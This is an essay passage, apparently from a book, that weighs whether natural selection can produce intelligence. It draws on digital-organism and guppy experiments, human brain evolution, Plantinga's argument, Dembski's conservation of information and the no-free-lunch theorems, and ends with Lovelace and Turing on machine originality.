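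An organism could earn extra processing time by performing any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 zeros and ones. The hardest was EQU, which compares two strings and writes a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logical operation among the basic instructions was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, so an organism had to combine at least five NANDs to perform EQU. Simple operations multiplied an organism's speed by 2, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

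When all nine operations earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU earned a reward, none of 50 populations evolved it, although they produced more distinct programs on average (about 21 million against 12 million). Lenski and colleagues also ran 360 populations in which one or two of the simpler operations earned nothing, and 124 of these evolved EQU. So evolving EQU required rewards for some of the simpler operations, but didn't depend on any particular one or two of them.

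The experimenters rewarded organisms for what they could do, however they did it, and set no target program for them to resemble. The 23 successful populations arrived at EQU by different routes. Lenski and colleagues traced one of them in detail. It took 111 steps from the ancestor to the first organism that could perform EQU. Of these, 45 increased fitness (the expected rate of reproduction), 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The last step before EQU was one of the most harmful, because it destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half. But when the experimenters reversed that mutation in the organism that had EQU, the organism lost EQU, which showed that the next mutation had made the harmful one useful.

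EQU depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions. Simpler operations also needed 22 of those 35, so most of them already had a use before EQU existed. But EQU would have looked irreducible to anyone who saw only the finished organism, because removing any one of the 35 destroyed it.

Lenski and colleagues consider the charge that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler operations that could serve as stepping stones. They reply that the theory of evolution requires such stepping stones, and that they also showed what happens without them. This answers the charge as it applies to the logic of selection, but it doesn't show that living things had stepping stones towards any particular ability, such as reasoning. An organism that can compare two strings is also not intelligent in any interesting sense, so we need evidence about brains to show that selection can produce intelligence.

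### Breeding for bigger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues bred guppies, small freshwater fish, for brain size. They could weigh a brain only after dissection, so they let each pair breed, killed the parents and then decided which offspring to keep. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* describes the design, which began with three separate populations of 75 pairs. In each population, they started one line with offspring from the quarter of pairs with the largest brains for their body length, and another with offspring from the quarter with the smallest. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9 per cent in brain size relative to body size, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*.

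They then tested whether the bigger brains were better. They placed a card with two symbols at one end of a female's tank and a card with four at the other, and put food only beside the number she had to learn. Later they showed the cards without food and recorded which way she swam first. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, report that large-brained females did better. If brain size made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 6 times in 1,000. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

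The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test measured learning, because the small-brained fish might have eaten less during training, or the large-brained ones might have been hungrier or already preferred the card with four symbols. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that all the fish fed every day, since the training food was the only food they got. They also tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant difference in preference. In a separate check, large-brained females were no more eager to eat than small-brained ones, but with a sample of only 24, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

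Later experiments mostly support the original result. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (2020) tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a harder task, in which the experimenters repeatedly switched which of two options brought food. Brain size predicted how well the fish learned, but not whether they discovered the efficient strategy of switching as soon as the food moved. So selection had improved an existing ability without giving the fish a new way to solve the problem.

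The lines also differ in temperament. In *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) link larger brains to a more proactive personality, and bolder fish might do better in some tests for reasons other than learning. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and would like to see similar work on mammals such as mice.

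Intelligent people did the selecting, but they selected only by weighing brains, which a machine with a set of scales could have done. They did not design a better brain or know which genes would change, and they learned only afterwards that a gene called Angiopoietin-1 was involved. The experiment cannot show that nature would make the same choices, because larger brains also have drawbacks. In another experiment, *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, large-brained females survived better among predators, but large-brained males did not. Whether a larger brain is an advantage evidently depends on the animal and where it lives.

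In a passage that Miconi quotes, Darwin wrote that natural selection "does not necessarily include progressive development", and asked what advantage an earthworm would gain from being highly organised. Miconi argues that the complexity of the most complex organisms can increase over time without any general push in that direction. Life began about as simple as it could be, so lineages that changed had more room to become complex than to become simpler. Natural selection can therefore produce intelligence without tending to produce it in every lineage.

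### The human case

Fossil skulls show that brains grew larger over human evolution. *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the skeleton known as Lucy, lived more than three million years ago and had a brain of around 450 cubic centimetres, slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. *Homo erectus*, which appeared nearly two million years ago, had a brain about twice that size on average, and later members of the species tended to have larger brains than earlier ones. The average human brain today is around 1,350 cubic centimetres.

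Human brain size did not increase at an extreme pace, although Clatterbuck says that human beings came to surpass other animals in "a shockingly short amount of evolutionary time", about six million years. An increase of 900 cubic centimetres in three million years is less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation, assuming 25 years to a generation. The actual growth was less steady than this average, but there was plenty of time for it.

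Brain size alone is an imperfect guide to intelligence. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, and *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from Indonesia, apparently made stone tools with a brain hardly bigger than Lucy's. Skulls also don't show why brains grew. The best reason to think that selection was responsible is the amount of energy brains use. A human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Such an organ would be unlikely to triple in size unless it helped its owners survive or reproduce.

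Selection also requires heritable differences, and people still have them. Identical twins have more similar intelligence test scores than fraternal twins do. Researchers commonly estimate from such comparisons that genetic differences account for about half of the variation in adult scores, although the figure depends on the population and its circumstances. Savage, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals*, found 205 regions of the genome linked to test scores, each with a very small effect. Cumulative selection can act on this kind of variation, but the finding does not prove that it did so in our ancestors. Some of the links may also reflect the homes that parents provide rather than the genes' effects on the child's brain.

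The gene ARHGAP11B exists only in the human line. It arose when a copying accident duplicated part of an older gene, after our ancestors had separated from those of chimpanzees. Florio and colleagues put it into the brains of mouse embryos (*Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion*, 2015). The embryos produced more of the cells that give rise to neurons in the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that supports much of our reasoning. In some of them the neocortex, which is normally smooth in mice, began to fold as a human one does. Other researchers have since identified a group of human genes called NOTCH2NL, which also arose by duplication and seem to keep such cells multiplying for longer.

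These genes show that an accidental change in DNA can increase the supply of neurons, which makes it easier to see how selection could enlarge the brain without anything planning it. None of them is a gene for intelligence, though, and a mouse embryo with a bigger neocortex is still far from having a human mind.

Clatterbuck thinks that a good account must also explain why other animals did not become like us. She objects to Darwin's view that human minds differ from animal minds only in degree, because if evolution only had to strengthen abilities such as memory and attention, it should have done so in many species. She also doubts the opposite view, because one mutation could hardly produce everything that distinguishes us. Dennett's answer relies heavily on language and culture. Once people could talk, they could learn in an afternoon what others had taken generations to work out, and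 some of what they learned made them better at thinking. On this account, selection produced brains that could learn from other people, and cultural change produced much of the rest of human intelligence. This is compatible with the argument from evolution, because the people who built up that culture lacked the abilities it eventually gave their descendants.

### Wallace and the brain that was too good

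Alfred Russel Wallace discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. The Digital Atlas of Ancient Life recounts that Darwin received a manuscript on it from Wallace, who was in Indonesia, in June 1858, and that two of Darwin's friends had it read with some of Darwin's own writing at the Linnean Society of London on 1 July. But by 1869, Wallace had decided that natural selection could not explain the human mind.

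Wallace had lived for years among peoples whom Europeans called savages, and he recognised that their brains were nearly as large and as capable as those of European philosophers, which many of his contemporaries denied. Yet he believed that their way of life needed a brain only a little better than an ape's. He argued that since natural selection can't favour an ability before it is useful, it could not have given them so much more ability than they needed, particularly in mathematics and music. He concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution. Darwin was dismayed, and told Wallace he hoped Wallace had not too completely murdered "your own and my child", meaning the theory of natural selection.

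Wallace was right that selection should not develop an organ that uses a lot of energy far beyond any present use. Later usefulness could not explain such an organ, because selection has no foresight. But Wallace underestimated how much people needed their brains. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin answered that the people Wallace described made weapons, traps and canoes and used fire, and that these were products of observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason. Hunter-gatherers also have to read tracks, know which plants are poisonous, and keep on good terms with neighbours who are as clever as they are.

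An ability can also have uses that played no part in its evolution. Writing is only a few thousand years old, so humans did not evolve to read, but most children can learn to, using eyesight, memory and language that first served other purposes. Mathematics may be similar. The digital organisms are a small-scale example, since most of the instructions needed for EQU were already used for simpler functions.

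This explains how people could have abilities that their ancestors never used, but nobody has a detailed history of mathematical talent. *What's wrong with evolutionary biology?* warns against drawing conclusions from such gaps. Our intuitions about natural selection are often poor, so when we struggle to see how it produced some complex trait, we are tempted to suppose that another creative force must have helped. The paper calls this an "argument from our ignorance" and says that critics who are not creationists make it too.

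### Plantinga on useful falsehoods

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga raises a different problem. Natural selection depends on how organisms behave, and their beliefs matter only through their effect on that behavior. He asks why we should expect this process to give us true beliefs.

His most famous illustration is a prehistoric man called Paul who meets a tiger. Paul would run away if he believed that tigers were dangerous and wanted to live. But he would also run away if he liked the idea of being eaten, thought this tiger unlikely to eat him, and went to look for one that was more likely to. Many combinations of false beliefs and odd desires would save his life equally well.

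Plantinga argues against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. He does not conclude that evolution is false, and as a Christian he thinks God could have used it to create us. Dennett sets out Plantinga's argument as follows.

1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our ways of forming beliefs are reliable is low.
2. Anyone who accepts naturalism and evolution, and sees this, has a reason to give up trusting those ways of forming beliefs.
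3. Nothing can remove that reason.
4. Anyone who has it has a reason to give up every belief formed in those ways, including belief in naturalism and evolution.
5. So accepting both naturalism and evolution defeats itself and is not rational.

In *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011), Plantinga quantifies the first premise. He argues that if the content of our beliefs doesn't affect our survival, we should give each belief an even chance of being true. With a thousand independent beliefs, the probability that at least three-quarters are true is then less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

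This threatens the argument from evolution, because that argument is meant to show what an unguided process can do. If Plantinga is right, anyone who believes that evolution was unguided and that nothing divine exists has no good reason to trust the biology the argument relies on.

Dennett replies that the first premise is false. Hearts are reliable pumps because animals with unreliable ones died, and eyes and ears are reliable sources of information for the same reason. Animals that are generally right about their surroundings do better than those with misleading senses. He admits that the argument would risk being circular if the theory of evolution were our only evidence that these organs work well. But people have independently measured the sharpness of an eagle's sight and an owl's hearing and found both excellent.

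The story about Paul also works only because it describes a single occasion. His beliefs about tigers have to guide him when he is hungry, looking after a child, or choosing where to sleep. A false belief that an odd desire happens to cancel out in one situation will usually get him killed in another, unless he has a new odd desire each time. True beliefs help him get what he wants, whatever that is. This matters especially for intelligence, which has to work in unfamiliar situations. The calculation with a thousand beliefs leaves this out because it is based on the assumptions that beliefs are independent of one another and have no effect on survival.

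Plantinga replies that Paul might believe every animal and plant is a witch. Whenever he saw a tiger, he would think "that witch is dangerous", which would be false but would guide him as well as a true belief. This shows that some kinds of error can survive selection, and the history of religion and medicine suggests that some have. But Paul would be wrong only about something that doesn't affect his actions. He would still be right about where the tiger was, how fast it could run and what it would do if it caught him.

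The theory of evolution itself seems further from the kind of truth that mattered to our ancestors, since being right about the origin of species would not have helped them escape predators. Dennett replies that people have developed tools that greatly improve the abilities they were born with. One of his examples is the straightedge, which lets anyone draw a much straighter line than they could freehand. Written records, measurement and open criticism have improved our beliefs in a similar way. We needed some reliable perception and memory to invent these tools, but we did not need an inborn talent for biology.

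Plantinga could object that we have to use our minds to check that the tools work. That is true, but someone who trusts the mind because God designed it also has to use the mind to reach the belief in God. Plantinga would say that the believer, unlike the naturalist, had no reason to doubt the mind to begin with. But the naturalist has such a reason only if the first premise is true, and the examples of Paul show at most that false beliefs can sometimes be useful.

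## Where the information in a genome comes from

Dawkins's program reached its line from *Hamlet* because Dawkins had typed the line into it. Some critics of evolution argue that the information in a genome that suits an organism to its surroundings must likewise have come from somewhere else, and that selection only moved it there. Many biologists would agree with that much, but they don't think the source had to be a mind.

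### From the environment into the genome

The geneticist Joe Felsenstein describes a simple case in the National Center for Science Education's *Has Natural Selection Been Refuted?* (2007). Suppose that at one position in a gene, the letters A, C, G and T each appear in a quarter of the copies in a population. Organisms with C leave 10 per cent more offspring than the others. After 84 generations, 99.9 per cent of the copies have C. At the start, identifying the letter in a copy took two bits of information. Now a guess of C is nearly always right, so selection has added almost two bits.

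These bits are about the environment. Among different predators or in a colder place, organisms with G might have left the most offspring, and the population would have ended up with G. If there are four equally likely environments and each favours a different letter, a biologist who reads the letter can work out which environment the population lived in. Before selection, she could have learned nothing about the environment from the letter. In this sense, selection transfers information from the environment into the genome. Nobody has to know the information beforehand. It exists in the environment only as the fact that some organisms do better there than others. Mutation alone cannot do this, because a random letter is unrelated to what helps an organism survive.

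### Bits per generation

The number of deaths limits how quickly selection can work. If one offspring in four survives to breed, a type's share of the population can at most quadruple in one generation, which happens when all its offspring survive. A type that starts as one in 1,024 therefore needs at least five generations to take over, since 4⁵ = 1,024. Picking one type out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so selection supplies at most two bits per generation. If a fraction *s* of offspring survives, the limit is log₂(1/*s*) bits per generation. The actual figure is lower, because many animals die for reasons unrelated to their genes.

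The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) that selection had added around 10⁸ bits of genetic information, or about 12 megabytes, over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when many of the main animal groups first appear as fossils. He measured information by how unlikely the same result would be by chance. He found that selection adds information in proportion to the "substitutional load", which is the reproduction a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces a worse one. His value for the load was 0.199 per generation in natural logarithms, or about 0.29 bits. The estimate is rough because it assumes a standard rate and depends on generation length.

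In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about artificial intelligence, tried to calculate how much information selection can maintain. He started from a rule of thumb, "one mutation, one death". A harmful mutation that kills one in 10,000 of its carriers will spread to about 10,000 of them before it causes a death, so a mild mutation eventually causes as many deaths as a severe one. Mammals make roughly one copying error per hundred million bases per generation, and he estimated that they undergo about one bit of selection in that time. He concluded that selection could protect at most a hundred million bases, or 25 megabytes, and that nearly all the rest of the human genome was junk.

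Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the result, and its results did not match. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and reported that the amount of information selection could maintain was inversely proportional to the square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple the amount. By that rule, the entire human genome could be meaningful. An animal with many harmful mutations is more likely to die than one with few, and all its mutations die with it, whereas Yudkowsky had assumed that each death removes one harmful mutation. He added a warning to the post and withdrew the figure of 25 megabytes, though he still thought that species gain only about a bit per generation.

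The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in the comments. He described an application in which much of the code appears at random, much of it follows mechanically from earlier code, and the programmer chooses only *K* bits. Far more than *K* bits of the finished application might do something useful. Yudkowsky accepted this for new information, and gave the example of a gene that is copied and then mutates, leaving two complicated proteins instead of one, but he replied that selection still has to protect every working base against copying errors.

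The physicist David MacKay had already found in 1999 that a population can gain information much faster with sexual reproduction. In his model, a population gains about one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation. With recombination, the shuffling of the parents' genes in their offspring, the number of bits it can gain per generation is on the order of the square root of the genome's size.

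To see why, take a genome with 10,000 positions, each with a good letter and a bad letter that are equally common in the population. Individuals have 5,000 good letters on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the better half breed, the parents have on average about 40 more good letters than the population did, and so will their offspring. If mating shuffles the positions thoroughly, this can continue until the population has almost all the good letters after about 200 generations, a gain of 10,000 bits at about 50 per generation. Without recombination, the same amount of selection could supply at most one bit per generation, so the same gain would take at least 10,000 generations. Recombination makes the process faster because it combines good letters from separate families, which would otherwise have to compete.

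Robert Worden argued in 1995 that the rate is usually a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, acknowledges that MacKay's result apparently contradicts his own. MacKay's model favours a high rate because every position matters equally and selection ranks individuals perfectly by their number of good letters. In nature, chance also affects survival, and an animal with excellent genes may still die in an accident.

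The lower estimates would seriously constrain recent human evolution. Six million years is about 240,000 generations of 25 years, so at one bit per generation our ancestors gained only 30 kilobytes after they separated from the ancestors of chimpanzees. If that is right, selection cannot have specified many new mental abilities one at a time. It could still have made a few changes with large effects on how the brain grows or learns.

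### Dembski's law of conservation of information

The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski argues that selection could never be the original source of the information in a genome, however long it operated. He is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are evidence of a designer.

In *No Free Lunch* (2002), Dembski claimed that natural causes cannot increase what he called complex specified information. Information is specified if it fits an independent description, such as "looks like a flower". It is complex if the probability of something fitting the description by chance is below 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, or about 500 bits.

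Felsenstein's reply uses a black-and-white photograph of a zinnia. He scrambled its pixels by a known rule, so anyone with the rule could restore the picture. Dembski's proof treats the scrambled picture as no less specified than the original, because it fits the description "looks like a flower when unscrambled". But a scrambled gene does an organism no good, even if a rule exists for unscrambling it. The description has to stay the same before and after a change, and for genes the relevant description is that they make an organism fit. Selection can increase information specified in this way. It added only two bits in the example with four letters, but the same process at 250 positions would add 500.

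Dembski later developed a more careful argument with the engineer Robert Marks. They describe evolution as a search for a target, such as a working gene. Let *p* be the probability that a blind search succeeds, and *q* the probability that the actual search does. They then define three quantities.

- Endogenous information is −log₂ *p*, the difficulty of the problem for blind search.
- Exogenous information is −log₂ *q*, the difficulty that remains for the actual search.
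- Active information is the difference between them, log₂(*q*/*p*).

The endogenous information for a single random attempt at Dawkins's line is the 133 bits it takes to specify the line. His program is almost certain to succeed, so its exogenous information is close to zero and its active information is close to 133 bits. Allowing the blind search a few thousand attempts would reduce the active information by only 11 or 12 bits.

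Dembski and Marks ask where the active information came from. In Dawkins's program, it came from Dawkins, who supplied the target. They generalise the question in *The Search for a Search* by considering a higher-level search, which is a search for a good way of searching. They count any process that ends by picking an item as a search, and describe it only by the probability it gives each item. Suppose we choose one of these searches at random, with every assignment of probabilities equally likely. No item has an advantage, so the average chance of hitting the target is still *p*. At most a fraction *p*/*q* of the searches can have a chance of *q* or better, because any larger fraction would by itself push the average above *p*. If a prize is in one of ten boxes, at most a fifth of all searches can have an even chance or better of finding it.

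The information needed to find a good search by luck, measured in bits, is therefore at least as large as the active information. In *The Conservation of Information*, Dembski (2006) makes the general claim that finding a successful search takes at least as much information as completing the original search.

Dembski has restated the argument several times since then. In the subtitle of a 2025 monograph, he claims that search processes only redistribute existing information. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he compares his law with the second law of thermodynamics, because both describe what cannot happen. He gives a less technical version in a 2026 ID the Future interview, *Bill Dembski Reveals the Hidden Cost of Information*. Someone looking for an Easter egg in a huge field has almost no chance of finding it until a helper starts saying "warmer" and "colder" through an earpiece.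 Most sequences of instructions would lead somewhere else, so Dembski asks how the helper came to give the right ones and, if the helper has a map, who put the X in the right place.

Dembski says much the same about monkeys typing Shakespeare. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott once told him that natural selection was like a technician who stands behind the monkey and whites out its mistakes. According to Mind Matters' *Information, Evolution & AI* (2025), he answers that the technician must already know the text.

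This is a good objection to the technician, who does have to know Shakespeare, but it doesn't apply to all computer models of evolution. Critics of the monograph discuss an exception in *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, a forum thread started by Roy. The program looks for the shortest network that connects a set of points, and it can add extra junctions. Dembski and his co-authors had found places where the programmer had tuned the code. But he used the same tuning for every set of points, and each set has a different shortest network, so he had not put the solutions in. He had supplied a way to measure the length of a network, as an environment in effect supplies a way to compare organisms.

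The mathematics behind the argument about higher-level searches is sound, but it concerns a search picked at random from a list of all possible searches, and we have no reason to think that nature's search was chosen that way. Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, point out that most of the searches on the list are unaffected by fitness, and that some move toward the least fit organisms. Once organisms reproduce and their genes affect how many offspring they leave, almost all the searches on the list are irrelevant.

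They illustrate this with an imaginary creature that has a sequence of 1,000 bases. Exactly 3,000 other sequences, called its neighbours, differ from its own by one base. At each step the creature changes to the fittest neighbour, or stays as it is if none is fitter. If it starts at a random sequence, a single step makes it about 3,000 times more likely to have the fittest sequence of all, because it can reach that sequence from any of that sequence's neighbours. If no other sequence is fitter than all its neighbours, up to about 10¹⁰⁷ starting sequences can lead to the fittest one within 49 steps.

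That is still a negligible share of the roughly 10⁶⁰² possible sequences. How far the creature gets with more time depends on how fitness varies from one sequence to the next. If each base contributes separately to fitness, the creature will reach the fittest sequence from any starting point in at most 1,000 steps. English also simulated the opposite case, in which neighbouring sequences are no more alike in fitness than any other two. The creature soon got stuck, though typically at a sequence fitter than 99.98 per cent of all sequences.

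This is less impressive than it sounds, because a sequence can be fitter than 99.98 per cent of the others and still be useless. Felsenstein suggests elsewhere, as a generous guess, that one sequence in 10²⁰ works at all, in which case such a sequence would almost certainly do nothing. *Intelligent Design explained* (2006), an article on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, mentions a result with the same limitation. After 916 random draws from a collection of any size, the probability of having found something in the top 1 per cent is 99.99 per cent. This helps engineers, who are often satisfied with the top 1 per cent, but it would not help with genes if almost all the sequences in the top 1 per cent did nothing. So differences in fitness are not enough unless similar sequences also have similar fitness.

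### The no-free-lunch theorems

The need for similarity explains why Dembski's earlier book relied on a 1997 result by the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready. The result concerns procedures that search many possibilities for one with a high score. The assignment of a score to each possibility is often called a landscape, with the scores as heights. Evolution resembles such a procedure if the possibilities are DNA sequences and the scores are their fitness.

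Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, states the basic theorem exactly. Let *V* be a finite set of possibilities and *S* a finite set of scores. A landscape is a function *f* that gives each member of *V* a score from *S*, so there are |*S*|^|*V*| possible landscapes, where the bars mean the number of members in a set. A search algorithm examines members of *V* one at a time, without repeats, and may use everything it has found so far to decide where to look next. Take any event that depends only on the first *k* scores found, such as at least one being above 90. Its probability, averaged over all landscapes with equal weight, is the same for every algorithm.

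The mathematician Häggström shows that the proof is short. Picking a landscape at random, with all landscapes equally likely, is the same as picking a score for each possibility separately, with all scores equally likely. The scores already seen then give no information about the rest, so it makes no difference where the algorithm looks next. He compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck spread face down on a table, where no method of turning over the cards is better than any other.

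Dembski uses the theorem to pose a dilemma. If the fitness landscape is like a random one, evolution will do no better than blind search, which would never produce an animal. If it isn't, somebody must have arranged it to suit evolution.

Wolpert rejected this use of his theorem. In a review of the book, he argued that the theorem does not cover coevolution, in which the fitness of one species depends on others that are also evolving. Felsenstein thinks this argument concedes too much, because it seems to grant that a single species in a fixed environment could not adapt. Häggström similarly objects that a version of the theorem for several species would be easy to prove and just as irrelevant.

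Their own objection is that real landscapes are nothing like random ones. In a random landscape, changing one base would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with a random sequence. Every child is born with some new mutations, so Häggström says we would all be dead if real landscapes were like this. Most mutations that have any effect are slightly harmful, but many mutations are harmless or nearly so, like the one that Felsenstein thinks probably makes lettuce taste bitter and metallic to him.

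Häggström uses a thought experiment to argue against giving all fitness landscapes equal weight, which Dembski could defend as the fair choice when we don't know what the landscape is like. Suppose we measure the fitness of 1,000 pairs of neighbouring sequences, each pair far from all the others. In every pair the two sequences turn out to have almost the same fitness, although fitness differs greatly between pairs. Any scientist would conclude that neighbours tend to have similar fitness. But someone who gave all landscapes equal weight would have to treat the fitness values as independent, and so would still expect the next pair to differ as much as two random sequences. Equal weighting therefore rules out learning anything about the landscape from experience.

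The other half of the dilemma is the claim that a smooth landscape needs a designer. Häggström calls this inference silly, since similar causes often have similar effects and scientists can usually explain why. Felsenstein and English attribute the smoothness to physics. Most forces and chemical reactions have little effect at a distance, so most parts of an organism interact weakly with most other parts. One critic in the forum thread mentioned above gives the example of a reaction in his earwax, which has little effect on the proteins in his toenail. Two slightly harmful changes will therefore usually be somewhat worse together than either is alone, and two helpful changes will usually be better, which would not be true in a random landscape.

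Winston Ewert, who wrote papers with Dembski and Marks, accepts part of this. The Panda's Thumb's *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015) quotes him as agreeing that weak interactions would make the landscape smoother than chance would, and that this would be a source of some active information. He doubts that it would be enough to account for living things, but says he has no proof. Dembski objects in his monograph that some physical processes are not smooth at all. That is true, but evolution requires only that enough changes have small effects.

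### Whether small steps can reach useful sequences

The French mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger had raised this problem in 1966, at a meeting of mathematicians and biologists in Philadelphia. He compared a genome to the text of a computer program. If we change characters in a program at random, he said, it almost always jams instead of computing something slightly different. He thought biologists had no explanation for why small changes to DNA should make small changes to the organism. Useful sequences might be too far apart for a process that can only take small steps to get from one to another.

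Some computer programs survive random changes often enough to evolve. The digital organisms of Lenski and colleagues did, partly because any sequence of instructions in their language would run. But people had chosen that language, so the experiment doesn't show whether DNA and proteins tolerate random changes equally well.

In 1970 the biologist John Maynard Smith answered a similar doubt about proteins with a word game, in which a player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, with a real word at every step. His example was WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, of which there are 20 main kinds, so it is like a word in a 20-letter alphabet. Maynard Smith argued that evolution needs working proteins to form a network connected by single amino acid changes. He said a network will form if *fN* is greater than 1, where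 *N* is the number of neighbours a protein has, meaning proteins one change away, and *f* is the fraction of them that work at least as well as it does in some environment. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, so more than one in 1,900 would have to work that well.

The word game also shows that sequences can be rare without being isolated. Only about one in a hundred four-letter strings is an English word. WORD has 100 neighbours, so if words were scattered at random, we would expect about one neighbour to be a word. At least ten are, including WARD, LORD, WORK and WOOD, because English words have patterns in common, as related proteins do.

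Experiments since then have mostly supported Maynard Smith. In 2004 Haiwei Guo and colleagues made random changes to a human enzyme that repairs DNA, and estimated that changing a single amino acid destroys its function about a third of the time. Most single changes therefore left the enzyme with some function. Maynard Smith's condition is stricter, because it requires the changed enzyme to work as well as before, and not all of these changes met it.

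In 2006, Daniel Weinreich and colleagues studied the orders in which bacteria could acquire five mutations that together make them about 100,000 times more resistant to an antibiotic. There are 120 such orders. In 102 of them, at least one step fails to increase resistance, so selection would not favour that step. In the other 18, every step increases resistance. Schützenberger was right that selection would not favour most routes, but evolution needs only one route in which each step is an improvement.

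These experiments began with proteins that already worked. In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched for working proteins among about six trillion random ones. They found four unrelated kinds that attach to ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy, and estimated that about one random sequence in 10¹¹ can do so. In 2004, the biologist Douglas Axe estimated that only one sequence in 10⁷⁷ would fold into a working part of a particular enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin. In ID the Future's *Irreducible Intelligence*, Dembski treats Axe's result as an example of specified complexity.

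The two figures do not directly conflict, because attaching to a molecule is easier than speeding up a chemical reaction. Axe extrapolated his from changes to a weakened version of the enzyme, and his critics say that this made the enzyme seem more fragile than it is. Even if he is right, his figure applies to one job done by one shape of protein, and it measures how rare working sequences are, not how far apart they are. How the first protein of each basic shape arose is still a fair question, and in most cases nobody knows in detail.

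Dembski returns to the word game in his monograph. He reports that no series of small changes can turn the one-letter word A into HYMN, ENVY, TOFU, OBEY or IDOL using a standard computer word list. His critics on the forum soon found routes with a larger vocabulary. They reached TOFU through O, OF, OFF and TOFF, a British word for a rich person that his list evidently lacked. To reach ENVY, they had to join EN and JOY into ENJOY and then go through ENVOY. They defended joining words by pointing out that genes join together too. Some of the words they used are very obscure, but the targets were out of reach only under one definition of a word. What counts as a working gene also varies, since a protein that is useless in one environment may be useful in another.

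### Why the world is regular

In a 2022 defence of his theorems, Dembski wrote that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information". His opponents believe something close to this, but without the "merely". The Panda's Thumb's *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) describes the information as already present in the way fitness changes between neighbouring genotypes, with selection transferring it into the genome. If a designer arranged this pattern of fitness, they needed to do so only once. The Panda's Thumb's *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID ... or something else (part 2)* (2009) points out that either a designer or just the laws of physics could have made the fitness landscape smooth enough for natural selection to work without further help.

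That leaves the question of why the laws of physics are such that small changes usually have small effects. Felsenstein and English say this is a question to argue about with cosmologists, since biologists study how organisms evolve under the laws we have. They are right that it falls outside biology, but it is still a real question. Natural selection cannot answer it, because organisms could not have evolved without some regularity to exploit.

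The same question arises for every way of learning from experience, because they all need a regular world. An engineer who improves a bridge by building models relies on similar bridges behaving similarly. In a random landscape, where similar designs behave no more alike than different ones, her intelligence would not help her. Selection's need for a regular world therefore does not show that it is a poor substitute for thought.

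Even if the conservation of information were a law, it would not show that intelligence must come from intelligence, because information and intelligence are different things. A telephone directory contains more information than most people could memorise, but it cannot reach any goals. The fact that most forces weaken with distance is not intelligent either. If the information in our genomes came from facts like that, through billions of years of births and deaths, then a less intelligent process produced us, and the argument from evolution is unaffected.

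To conclude that a mind was involved, Dembski has to say that the physical facts must have come from one. But his helper in the field needed a map, and whoever drew the map needed to know where the egg was. By the same reasoning, a designer who knew which laws would lead to living things must have got that information somewhere. Dembski could answer that only a mind can originate information. That might be true, but it is the point in dispute, and neither his theorem about searches nor the no-free-lunch theorems are about minds. Philo made the same complaint about Cleanthes, who wanted to stop at a designer but would not let Philo stop at generation.

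## Whether a machine can outdo its maker

The same dispute arises over machines, where we know what the makers put in. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to perform. Many people have concluded from this that no machine can be cleverer than its programmer, which would make the adequacy principle true at least of machines.

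Lovelace was more or less right that a computer only follows its program, but we can tell a machine to do something we don't know how to do ourselves. Someone who has forgotten the four-digit code of a safe can have a machine try all 10,000 codes until the safe opens. He could have tried them himself with enough patience, so this machine is only faster than he is. It is less obvious that a machine could become better than its programmer at something that takes judgement, such as chess.

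### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that machines might be able to originate something, even though Lovelace had no evidence of it. He added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital computer, including any that could originate something.

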